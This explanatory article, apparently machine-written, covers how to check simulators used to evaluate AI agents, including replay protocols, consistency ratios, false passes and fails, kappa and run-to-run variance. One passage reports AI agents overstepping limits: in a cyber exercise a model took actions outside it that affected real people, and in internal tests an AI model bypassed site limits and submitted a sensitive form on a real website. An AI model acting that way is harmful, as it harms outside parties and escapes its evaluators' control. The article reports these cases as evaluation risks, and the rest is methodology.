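# Checking a simulator against the real environment: agreement on agent rankings and on task passes and failures

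## Testing an agent in a simulator instead of the real environment

A surrogate evaluator is a simulator that developers use in place of the real environment to test an AI agent. The agent may be a language model that shops on websites or answers customers, or a program that controls a robot arm. Developers count how many of a set of tasks the agent completes in the simulator and use that count to estimate how it would have done in the real environment. This is usually cheaper, faster and safer than a real test. Its accuracy depends on how closely the simulator's results agree with those from the real environment, which developers can check only by running some of the same tests in both.

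### Agents, tasks and outcome tables

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as the text of a web page or a camera image, chooses an action, and receives the next observation, until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that simulate text environments, formally defines an agent as a function from the history of the interaction to the next action. Robotics papers call this function a policy.

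A task consists of a starting situation, a goal, and a rule for deciding whether the agent reached the goal. In WebShop, an artificial online shop, a task might ask for a blue men's henley shirt in size medium for under 50 dollars, and the agent passes if it buys the correct item. In TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, the agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and put the milk on the stove. The rule can be faulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of agent benchmarks, cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. A simulator that faithfully reproduces a faulty rule will mislead its users even though it agrees with the real environment.

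An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it passes. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, 200 WebShop tasks, and it passed 29, a success rate of 14.5%. An outcome table also shows which tasks each agent passed. It has one row per agent and one column per task, and each cell records a pass or a fail. Checking a simulator requires two outcome tables for the same agents and tasks, one from the real environment and one from the simulator.

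The real environment is whatever the simulator imitates, and it may itself be artificial. Huang and colleagues treat WebShop, a shopping site with no warehouse or customers, and TextWorld, a game engine, as real environments because the simulators under study are language models that imitate them. Even a simulator that matched WebShop perfectly would not show how an agent would perform on a commercial site.

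### Why developers use simulators

The most common reason to test an agent in a simulator is to save time. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, points out that a robot can act only as fast as its hardware moves, that a single action by an agent doing machine-learning engineering, such as training a model, can take days, and that validating a scientific discovery can take months. Simulated runs can happen in parallel on ordinary computing hardware, and nobody has to reset a robot's workspace between attempts. However, if the simulator is a learned model, somebody must first record real interactions to train it. For Word2World, a language model fine-tuned to predict what a text environment returns next, the developers recorded between 40,000 and 70,000 runs in each of five environments. Collecting that much data is worthwhile when the simulator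 is then used for many tests.

Live tests can also do harm. Yang gives the example of an agent in a real user's account, where it could move money or do something irreversible. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A simulator therefore prevents such harm only if the agent cannot act outside it. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form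 on a real website, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic describes the form submission in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

### Kinds of surrogate evaluator

Any surrogate evaluator must produce what the agent would have observed in the real environment after each action, and determine at the end whether the agent succeeded. The main kinds differ in how they do both.

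Physics simulators are the oldest kind of simulator in robotics. They compute the motion of bodies from hand-written equations and render the images a camera would take. The program stores the position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, for example. Yang attributes the gap between these simulators and reality to visual differences between rendered and real images and to differences between simulated and real physics.

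A learned video model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on recordings. It takes the images so far and the robot's next commands, and generates the frames that should follow. The policy then chooses its next commands based on those frames, and the cycle repeats. Generated video contains no object positions to look up, so developers often use a second model, which takes in both images and text, to rate whether the robot succeeded. Either model can make errors. The video may show a cup rising when the real gripper would have slipped, or the judging model may misread an accurate video.

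Video models of this sort are world models, that is, learned models that predict what an environment returns after each action. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the text-based variety, a text world model M takes the current state s(t) and an action a(t) and returns a prediction of the next state in words:

ŝ(t+1) = M(s(t), a(t))

A simulator may predict a web page, terminal output, an API response or a user's reply. The simulators in Huang and colleagues' experiments also return a 0 or 1 for whether the task is complete. In a shopping task, the model that generates the shop's pages therefore also labels the purchase as complete or incomplete.

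The similarity between a simulator's text and the real text is a poor guide to the simulator's quality, though many developers have relied on it. Huang and colleagues took 100 real observations and deleted either irrelevant content or the one object that the agent needed next. On a score of word overlap, where 1 means identical, the observations without irrelevant content got 0.80 and those without the crucial object got 0.96. The more damaging deletion scored higher because it removed fewer words. Comparing pass or fail verdicts from the simulator and the real environment avoids this problem.

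Language models that imitate tools are a narrower case of the text world model. Developers give a language model a description of a tool, such as a flight-booking system, and have it write the tool's responses to the agent. This needs no database or airline account, but nothing guarantees that the model's response at step nine will be consistent with a booking it confirmed at step three. Li and colleagues note that free-form text only weakly constrains consistency. They describe an alternative in which the language model writes a program that answers the agent's calls. This makes the behaviour repeatable and enforces the rules, at least in domains whose rules can be stated precisely.

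In tests of customer-service agents, developers also have to supply the customer. A simulated user is a language model instructed to seek something, such as a refund, and to write messages accordingly. According to Caban, developers use simulated users because real people are slow and expensive at the scale of an evaluation. Simulated users are harder to check than simulated tools because a booking system has one correct response to a given call, while two real customers in the same position may write quite different messages.

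### False passes and false fails

A simulator can give the wrong result for a task in two ways. A false pass is a task that the agent passes in the simulator but fails in the real environment, and a false fail is the reverse. Many papers call these "false positives" and "false negatives" respectively, but some swap the two names, so readers may need to check each paper's definitions.

Huang and colleagues describe a false fail in a TextWorld game where the agent had to carry a lettuce to a stove. In the real game, the agent finished in eight steps. In a Word2World simulator, the first seven steps went the same way. Then the agent walked south out of the kitchen, and when it tried to go back north, the simulator returned a message that there was no way through. The simulated map had become inconsistent, and the agent wandered until it hit the 50-step limit. False passes tend to occur when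 a simulator leaves out an obstacle or produces text that looks like the end of a successful run.

The base rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent passes in reality, limits which errors are possible. An agent that passes no tasks in reality cannot have false fails, and one that passes every task cannot have false passes. Each false pass raises the simulated success rate by one divided by the number of tasks, and each false fail lowers it by the same amount. The simulated rate therefore equals the base rate whenever there are as many false passes as false fails, even if many verdicts are wrong.

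### Three questions about agreement

A simulator can agree with the real environment in at least three ways. It can rank the agents in the same order, give the same pass or fail result on each task, or give each agent the same success rate. The invented example below has three agents, six tasks and three simulators. Each cell lists the tasks the agent passes.

| Agent | Real environment | Lenient simulator | Scrambled simulator | Close simulator |
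|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| C | 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1, 4 | 3, 6 |

In the real environment, agent A passes four of the six tasks, B passes three and C passes two. The lenient simulator gives them six, five and four passes. It ranks the agents correctly but adds two false passes to each, which raises every success rate by 33 percentage points. A team could use it to choose the best agent, but not to decide whether A is ready for release, because it shows A passing all six tasks.

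The scrambled simulator reproduces the agents' ranking and all three success rates exactly, but only 4 of its 18 pass/fail results match the real environment, and none match for agent B. Anyone using it to choose which of an agent's failures to fix would mostly work on the wrong tasks.

The close simulator gets 16 of 18 verdicts right, and its average success rate across the three agents, one half, matches the real one exactly. Its only errors are on task 4, where it wrongly fails A and wrongly passes B. These two errors put B ahead of A, so the close simulator is the only one of the three that ranks the wrong agent first, even though it is by far the most accurate on single tasks.

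If a simulator and the real environment agree on whether each agent passes or fails each task, they also agree on every agent's success rate, and therefore on how the agents rank. In practice, agreement is good but not perfect, so a high score on one of these measures does not guarantee a high score on the others.

Huang and colleagues' results on TextWorld look much like those of the lenient simulator. Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest agent, passed none of the 200 real games but 42.5% of the simulated ones, giving 85 false passes. The slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B passed 3.5% of the real games and 37.5% of the simulated ones. Three much stronger agents passed 87%, 97% and 100% of the real games, and all three passed every simulated game. Huang and colleagues conclude, from a statistic that compares rankings, that the simulator preserved the order of agents well. That is broadly fair, since the strong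 agents stayed far above the weak ones, but the two weakest agents changed places and the three strongest tied.

On WebShop, Qwen3-8B had similar success rates in the real environment (14.5%) and the simulated one (16.5%), but its pass-or-fail results on individual tasks matched only 77.8% of the time.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

Papers on simulators often call agreement with reality "calibration", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Huang and colleagues use the term for whether success and failure on a task mean the same thing in the simulator as in the real environment. Caban uses "simulation calibration" for agreement between an agent's success rates with simulated and with real users. The scrambled simulator in the table is perfectly calibrated by Caban's definition but very poorly calibrated by Huang and colleagues'.

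In forecasting and much of machine learning, calibration is instead a property of stated probabilities. A model is calibrated in this sense if the agent passes about 70% of the tasks to which the model gives a 70% chance of success. But if an agent passes half its tasks, a model that gives every task a 50% chance is calibrated even though it doesn't help distinguish the tasks the agent passes from those it fails.

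To engineers, calibrating a physics simulator means adjusting its parameters, such as the friction of a table top or the delay of a motor, until simulated movements match measured ones. This may well bring the simulator's pass and fail results closer to the real ones, but it does not establish that they are close. A simulator with the right friction can still render images that confuse the policy, and the engineers would notice only when they compared the policy's simulated passes and failures with its real ones.

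## Pairing simulated runs with real runs

Developers fill in the two outcome tables by giving an agent each task twice, once in the real environment and once in the simulator. Both runs have to start from the same situation. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a mug might be in any of several closed cabinets, and a simulator that isn't told which one has to guess. In *From Word to World*, which introduced Word2World, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their simulator a full description of each ALFWorld game at the start, including objects the agent could not yet see. They did the same for SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory. In TextWorld and WebShop, the simulator had no such description and had to make up whatever the agent had not yet seen.

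An agent can pass the same task in both the simulator and the real environment even if the simulator was inaccurate. The agent may have passed the simulated task with a command that the real environment would reject. Li and colleagues detect this by replaying the simulated actions in the real environment.

### Real run, simulated run and replay

The protocol has three steps:

1. The agent attempts the task in the real environment.
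2. The agent attempts the same task in the simulator, which returns an observation after each action and signals when the task is complete.
3. The researchers execute the actions from the simulated run, unchanged and in the same order, in the real environment. The real environment's own rule determines whether they completed the task.

The consistency ratio compares the third step with the first:

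consistency ratio = replay success rate ÷ real success rate

If an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks in reality and 40 of its 100 replays succeed, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio can exceed 1 because an agent may find working solutions to more tasks in the simulator than in its real run.

Li and colleagues tested seven agents, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 200 test games per environment. They built two Word2World models, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Llama-3.1-8B, and obtained these average ratios:

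| Environment | Qwen-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SciWorld | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Each of these averages is the mean replay rate divided by the mean real rate, so agents that pass many tasks count for more. On WebShop with the Qwen-based model, GPT-4o-mini passed 6% of the real tasks and 1% of its replays succeeded, a ratio of 0.16. A plain mean of the seven agents' ratios would be 0.59 instead of 0.67.

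Li and colleagues attribute the low WebShop ratios mainly to search. Each query can return a different set of products, and the simulator often generates the wrong ones. When they started simulated runs with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Checking single observations would not have revealed the problem. The Qwen-based model reproduced 79% of WebShop observations exactly and only 71% of TextWorld observations, yet its replays worked far more often in TextWorld. This mismatch arises partly because TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, and exact matching counts a different wording as an error.

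The ratio also depends on the agent. The training recordings all came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents take actions that are rare in them. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, Li and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o recordings with an equal number from four different agents. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

Ratios from different studies are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues later tested the same version of GPT-4o with the Qwen-based Word2World model on WebShop and got a ratio of 0.92, against 0.56 in the original study. The replay success rates were similar, at 17.5% in the later study and 16.5% in the original. The ratios differed mainly because GPT-4o passed 19.0% of tasks in the later study's real runs and 29.4% in the original study's. The simulator plays no part in real runs, so that gap must have another cause, possibly different agent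 settings.

### Matching successes task by task

Huang and colleagues used the protocol to test whether a different training method makes a text simulator more faithful. They trained Word2World models further to make BehR models, and used both as simulators. They ran four agents (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and GPT-5) on 200 WebShop tasks and 200 TextWorld games. All four ran at temperature 0, which means they always picked the most probable next token.

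BehR training is based on how the simulator's text affects an agent's next action, not on how closely it matches the recorded text. For each recorded step, the simulator generates five candidate observations. A fixed language model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, estimates how likely the recorded next action is after each candidate and after the real observation. The reward for a candidate is

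R = −|ℓ(predicted) − ℓ(real)|

where ℓ is the log-probability of the recorded action, averaged over its tokens. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the action is equally likely after both observations. Because of the absolute value, errors in either direction lower the reward. If the simulator leaves out the product that the agent needs, the recorded click becomes less likely. If it leaves out distracting products, the click may become too likely, and the simulated task is then easier than the real one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the simulator so that it generates high-reward observations more often.

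To compare the simulators, Huang and colleagues introduced a second ratio, which counts only the tasks that the agent solved in reality:

pairwise consistency ratio = tasks passed both in the real run and on replay ÷ tasks passed in the real run

The two ratios can be far apart. On WebShop with the BehR model, Qwen3-8B passed 29 of 200 real tasks, and 27 of its 200 replays succeeded. The consistency ratio is 27 ÷ 29, or 0.931. The pairwise ratio is only 0.483, which corresponds to 14 of the 29 tasks:

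| | Replay succeeds | Replay fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes the real task | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| Agent fails the real task | 13 | 158 | 171 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Replay failed on 15 tasks that the agent had solved in reality and succeeded on 13 that it had not. These errors nearly cancel in the totals, which are 27 successes in replay and 29 in reality. The two sets of successes share 14 tasks, many more than the 4 or so expected if the successful replays had fallen on tasks at random.

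With the original Word2World model, 10 of the 29 tasks stayed solved, so BehR training added four. When reinforcement learning rewarded word overlap instead, nine stayed solved, which suggests that the improvement came from the BehR reward. Across all 16 combinations of agent, environment and base model, BehR training raised the pairwise ratio in 13 and left it unchanged in 3, with a mean gain of 0.051. Huang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0002, but their test treats the 16 comparisons as independent, although the results come from only four BehR models, each trained once. The evidence that BehR training raises the ratio is fairly convincing, but the size of the gain could change if they repeated the training.

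The pairwise ratio is a measure of recall, the share of the tasks the agent really solved that replay recovers. It excludes tasks the agent failed in reality, so false passes don't affect it. Qwen3-0.6B had 85 false passes in TextWorld and no real passes, so its pairwise ratio would be zero divided by zero, and a report that gave only this ratio would omit all 85 errors.

To know whether they can trust a simulated pass, developers need a different figure, the share of simulated passes that succeed on replay. For Qwen3-8B and the BehR model on WebShop, the published totals set an upper limit on this share. The agent passed 34 tasks in simulation and 27 replays succeeded, so at least 7 of the 34 simulated passes failed on replay.

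### Simulated successes that fail on replay

The largest gap between simulated and replay success comes from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests two simulators, neither of which involved training a model. The first is a language model prompted with a description of the environment and the interaction history. The second, Trace2Env, gives a language model a reference work compiled from recorded runs, which contains the available commands, examples of their results and inferred rules. It also keeps a record of what has changed during the current run. The agent attempted 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks.

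| Environment and simulator | Real | Simulated | Replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.032 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.914 |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.529 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.706 |

In Long and colleagues' ALFWorld example, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with "put", a command the game does not support. The prompted model replied that the box was in place and maintained that error until the agent had "completed" the task. On replay, the real game rejected the command and the box stayed in the agent's inventory. Trace2Env correctly replied that nothing had happened. The agent then checked its inventory, asked for help and found the valid command, "move". ALFWorld tasks typically require putting an object somewhere, so a wrong rule about this one verb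 could account for many of the failed replays.

The prompted model would look excellent if judged only on its pass and fail verdicts, because the agent passed nearly every task in both settings. The agent passed 93 of the 100 tasks in reality and 97 in the simulator, so the verdicts must have matched on at least 90. The same calculation guarantees only 81 matches for Trace2Env. A simulator that passed every task regardless of the agent's actions would match on 93.

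A team that wanted only this agent's success rate could have used the prompted model's 97% without much harm. But the prompted model would probably also pass a second agent that used "put" and could not work out the right command, and the team would discover the mistake only in the real environment.

### Agents cannot react during a replay

The 3% replay rate is also a poor estimate of the agent's real pass rate, which was 93%. In a real run, the agent would see that "put" had failed and could try something else, but a replay continues with the remaining actions regardless, so a single early mismatch can spoil all of them.

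Qwen3-32B had a similar result in TextWorld. It passed 97% of the real games and every game in the Word2World simulator, so the simulator was right about nearly every outcome. But only 49% of the agent's action sequences from the simulator succeeded when replayed in the real game. GPT-5 scored 100% in the real run, the simulated run and the replay. Huang and colleagues recommend replay as the definitive validation of a simulator. Replay is a good test of whether a particular simulated success was genuine, but it is too strict as a test of whether the simulator predicts what the agent can do.

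Replay is even more fragile with robots, because a difference of a few millimetres can change when a gripper touches an object. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) replayed in the opposite direction. It took the commands from 3,525 recorded runs in which a human operator controlled a real robot, and executed them in a physics simulator matched to the robot and its workspace. On average over seven tasks, 97.8% of the recordings succeeded in the simulator, but this figure includes retries. Whenever a replay failed, software shifted the objects slightly around their estimated starting positions and ran the commands again, until the replay succeeded or reached a retry limit. So for nearly every recording, some starting position close to the estimate worked.

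Wang and colleagues tested robot policies in the real workspace and in the simulator, letting them respond to what the cameras showed instead of using replay, and compared the success rates. This includes the policies' ability to recover, but it cannot show whether a given sequence of simulated movements would have worked on the real robot.

### Timeouts in WebShop

Huang and colleagues capped every run at 50 steps and analysed run lengths for four Qwen3 agents (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 14B). In the real WebShop, none of these agents reached the cap, and their runs lasted 8 to 17 steps on average. In the simulators, 82% to 97% of the runs reached it. Huang and colleagues explain that the simulators do not faithfully reproduce the signal that a purchase is complete, so the agents keep browsing.

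As a result, a failure in the simulator usually has a different cause from a failure in the real shop. In the real shop, 72% of Qwen3-0.6B's failures were purchases of the wrong item, while about three quarters of the failures of the 4B and 14B models came from stopping without buying anything. In the simulators, about 99% or more of the failures were timeouts. If an agent buys the wrong shirt in the real shop and times out in the simulated one, the outcome tables record agreement, although the simulator did not reproduce the mistake. Simulated runs would therefore mislead developers who read them to find out why an agent fails.

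Timeouts also account for most of the lost successes in the Qwen3-8B example. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the pairwise ratio using only tasks whose simulated run ended before the step limit, it rose from 0.483 to 0.824. Given the totals above, the new ratio must be 14 of 17 tasks, so of the 15 real successes lost on replay, 12 had simulated runs that timed out and 3 had simulated runs that ended normally. The higher ratio helps locate the fault, but it should not replace the lower one as a measure of the simulator, because it excludes the 76% of simulated runs that timed out.

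### Errors made by the judge

A simulator can give the wrong pass or fail result even when every observation is right. In the Qwen-based Word2World model, which generates its own completion signal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45.6% of the SciWorld tasks, but 58.0% of its runs succeeded when replayed in the real environment. The simulator therefore recorded a failure on at least 12% of the tasks for actions that complete the task in the real environment.

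Other simulators use a separate language model as the judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, measured how much of the error comes from such a judge and how much from the simulated observations. Gecko is a simulator that imitates software tools, such as a file system, from their descriptions. Zhang and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's solutions to tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, as successes or failures with the benchmark's official checker. The judge then assessed the same solutions twice, first with the real tools' responses and then with Gecko's simulated ones.

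| Responses shown to the judge | Real successes judged as successes | Real failures judged as failures |
|---|---|---|
| From real tools | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| From simulated tools | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Even with real responses, the judge missed 3.3% of the successes and passed 12.5% of the failures. Simulated responses raised the share of missed successes by 5.4 percentage points, to 8.7%, and left the share of wrongly passed failures unchanged. A team that saw only the second row might try to reduce the false passes by improving the simulated tools, although the judge makes just as many with real ones. (The equal rates could still hide some simulator errors, if simulated responses made the judge wrong about some failures and right about others.)

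The comparison works because Zhang and colleagues held the agent's actions fixed, so only the responses could change the judge's verdict. It therefore does not measure how an inaccurate response would have changed the agent's next action. Measuring that requires a fresh run in the simulator.

### Differences between runs due to chance

An agent often passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. Real and simulated verdicts would therefore differ on some tasks even if the simulator were a perfect copy of the real environment.

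Suppose that an agent passes a certain task with probability p, and that separate attempts are independent. Two real runs both pass with probability p × p and both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If an agent passes a task with probability p, two independent real runs have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.7, this is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. It is 0.82 at p = 0.9, and its minimum is 0.5, at p = 0.5. A perfect simulator would agree with a single real run just as often, so 58% agreement on tasks with p = 0.7 would not be evidence of a fault in the simulator.

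This is the upper limit for a simulator that reproduces the agent's variability, but a less faithful simulator can exceed it. If the agent passes a task in the real environment with p = 0.7, a simulator in which it always passes would match a real run 70% of the time. That is higher agreement than a perfect copy would reach, even though the simulator wrongly shows that the agent never fails.

Over a set of tasks, the ceiling is the average of p² + (1 − p)², so it depends on how the agent's successes are spread across the tasks. If an agent always passes 70% of the tasks and always fails the rest, the ceiling is 1. If it has a 70% chance of passing each task, its success rate is the same but the ceiling is 0.58.

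In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) provide data for estimating the ceiling for a real agent. They ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so 37.4% of the problems had both passes and failures. On these problems, two of the five attempts picked at random agree 60% of the time if the results split four to one, and 40% of the time if they split three to two. Two runs of this agent therefore agree on between 78% and 85% of all the problems.

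The same figures give a benchmark for the pairwise ratio. When two runs disagree, the first is the successful one half the time on average, so a second real run would solve only 67% to 78% of the problems that the first run solved. So 1 is the wrong standard of comparison for an agent that varies this much. WebShop may be more or less variable than these coding tasks, and the figures therefore don't show how much of the 0.483 for Qwen3-8B is due to chance.

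Huang and colleagues used temperature 0 to limit such variation, but this setting does not eliminate it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. They attribute such differences partly to rounding and to the way servers process requests in batches. A small early difference can then change the agent's later actions.

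### What repeated runs add

The simplest remedy is to run the agent at least twice in the real environment. Developers can then check whether the simulator matches a real run as often as another real run does. If the simulator matches a real run on 75% of tasks and two real runs match on 80%, a perfect simulator would raise agreement by only about 5 percentage points. Without the second real run, the mismatches on the other 25% of tasks would all look like simulator errors.

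With more runs, developers can estimate p for each task in both environments and compare the estimates. This also exposes the simulator that always passes a task whose real p is 0.7, because ten real runs would give about seven passes and ten simulated runs would give ten.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, offer a way to summarise an agent's variability. They divide the variance of the results into a part due to differences between tasks and a part due to differences between attempts at the same task. The first part as a share of the total is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on the same task, and 0 if it has the same chance on every task. For an agent with an average success rate of m, the expected agreement between two runs is

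1 − 2 × (1 − ICC) × m × (1 − m)

GPT-5 passed 44.2% of the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. Its ICC was 0.629, and two of its runs would agree on about 82% of those questions. GPT-4o was much less consistent, with an ICC of 0.304, but two of its runs would agree on about 91%, because it passed only 6.6% of the questions and usually failed both times.

Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 attempts per question on more structured tasks, and after 32 or more on complex reasoning. Few teams can afford that many real robot trials or live web sessions. If they only need an average success rate, they should spend a fixed budget on more tasks instead of repeated attempts. With n tasks and T attempts at each, the variance of the average is

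σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ (nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts. For a fixed number of runs nT, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as n grows. In an example with 400 runs and σ_b² five times as large as σ_w², testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing 10 tasks 40 times each.

Checking agreement on individual tasks requires repeating at least some of them, because one attempt per task cannot separate chance from simulator error, however many tasks there are. A team with a limited budget could run every task once in reality and repeat a random subset to estimate how often real runs of the same task agree. This would avoid doubling the cost.

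## Agreement on which tasks pass and fail

Once an agent has attempted a task both in reality and in the simulator, the two verdicts can combine in four ways. Counting the tasks in each combination gives a two-by-two table, in which the letters stand for numbers of tasks:

| | Real pass | Real fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | a (correct pass) | b (false pass) | a + b |
| Simulated fail | c (false fail) | d (correct fail) | c + d |
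| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

Huang and colleagues published such counts for three of their agents, each tested on the same 200 TextWorld games. With Word2World as the simulator, the small agent Qwen3-1.7B had 6 correct passes, 69 false passes, 1 false fail and 124 correct fails. With the BehR model, it had 5, 34, 2 and 159. Either way, a + c is 7, the number of real games the agent passed. (The paper describes false passes as tasks that fail on replay, but these totals match the agent's own real run, so the comparison must be with that run.)

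### Statistics from the table

Seven statistics are commonly used. The values below are for Qwen3-1.7B in TextWorld. Raw agreement comes from the paper, and the other values are calculated from its counts.

| Statistic | Formula | Word2World | BehR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (a + d) ÷ n | 65.0% | 82.0% |
| Sensitivity | a ÷ (a + c) | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| Specificity | d ÷ (b + d) | 64.2% | 82.4% |
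| Share of simulated passes that are real | a ÷ (a + b) | 8.0% | 12.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e) | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Matthews coefficient | (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| McNemar's statistic | (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) | 66.1 | 28.4 |

Raw agreement counts false passes and false fails equally, so it would be 65% whether the 70 errors were all false passes, all false fails or a mixture.

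Sensitivity is the share of real passes that the simulator also passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it also fails. A simulator that passed every task would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%, and one that failed every task would have the reverse. Sensitivity has the same denominator as the pairwise consistency ratio, but it uses the simulator's own result instead of the result of a replay. For Qwen3-1.7B, sensitivity is calculated from seven games, so the fall from 85.7% to 71.4% is a difference of one game.

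In Word2World, 6 of this agent's 75 simulated passes (8%) were real, a share that many papers call precision. Precision depends on the agent as well as the simulator. With the same sensitivity and specificity, an agent that passed half its real games would have a precision of about 71%. Precision measured on one agent is therefore weak evidence of the precision for another agent with a different real pass rate.

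### Three denominators for false passes

Huang and colleagues' main result is that false passes fell from 42.5% to 9.5% of all 200 games for Qwen3-0.6B, and from 34.5% to 17.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. The 69 false passes of Qwen3-1.7B in Word2World are 34.5% of all games, 35.8% of the games it actually failed and 92% of its simulated passes.

Papers use "false positive rate" for more than one of these shares. In statistics it means b ÷ (b + d), the share of real failures that the simulator passes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents that act in the physical world, points out a published "false-positive rate" that is one minus precision, the share of passes that are false. *ARGUS* (2026), which introduces a method for simulating users, also divides by the number of passes. Its false positives are conversations in which the agent succeeded although the simulated user broke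 the rules of its role, for example by revealing important information too early. Its rates, 48.1% to 60.6% for earlier user simulators and 33.6% for ARGUS, are therefore not comparable with Huang and colleagues' figures.

### Agreement expected by chance

Two sets of verdicts agree on some tasks by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would result if the simulator gave out the same number of passes at random:

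p_e = s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

Here s is the simulated success rate and r is the real one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Qwen3-1.7B passed 37.5% of the games in Word2World and 3.5% in the real environment, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.375 × 0.035 + 0.625 × 0.965, or 61.6%. The observed agreement of 65% is only 3.4 percentage points higher, and kappa is 0.09. With the BehR model, chance agreement is 78.4%, observed agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. Kappa is low despite fairly high agreement because the agent failed 193 of the 200 real games, so even failures assigned at random would nearly always be correct. From Word2World to the BehR model, chance agreement rises by almost as much as observed agreement, because the BehR model passes fewer games. Further analysis is needed to tell whether the BehR model is more accurate or only stricter.

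Kappa becomes useless when an agent passes none or all of the real tasks:

| Agent and simulator | Correct passes | False passes | False fails | Correct fails | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Word2World | 0 | 85 | 0 | 115 | 57.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, BehR | 0 | 19 | 0 | 181 | 90.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5, Word2World | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined |
| GPT-5, BehR | 199 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99.5% | 0 |

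Kappa, calculated here from the published counts, is zero for Qwen3-0.6B with both simulators, although one has 66 fewer false passes than the other. For GPT-5, a single false fail gives a kappa of zero at 99.5% agreement. Kappa is zero in these cases because each agent's real verdicts are all the same, so it isn't evidence of a bad simulator. The counts can't show whether the simulator separates real passes from real failures, but they do show how often it wrongly passes an agent that fails every real task or wrongly fails one that passes every real task.

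Kappa is also unstable when the base rate is close to 0 or 1. In *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), three people checked 960 generated robot videos for defects such as a duplicated or vanishing robot arm. Pairs of annotators agreed 99.65% of the time, yet kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.44. It was low because a majority found such a defect in just two videos, and with so few positive cases, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

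The Matthews coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of verdicts, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. It is always at least as far from zero as kappa, and the two are equal when there are as many false passes as false fails. For Word2World, kappa is 0.09 and the coefficient is 0.19 because there are many more false passes than false fails. Swapping the numbers of false passes and false fails changes neither statistic, so these statistics alone don't show whether a simulator is lenient or harsh. The coefficient is undefined if either the real or the simulated verdicts are all the same, so it can't be computed for any of the four rows above.

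### Comparison with a simulator that fails every task

A simple test of a simulator's raw agreement is to compare it with that of a simulator that ignores the agent and fails every task. If the agent's real success rate is r, the always-fail simulator agrees with the real environment on a share 1 − r of the tasks. The figures below for this simulator are calculated from the real success rates that Huang and colleagues report.

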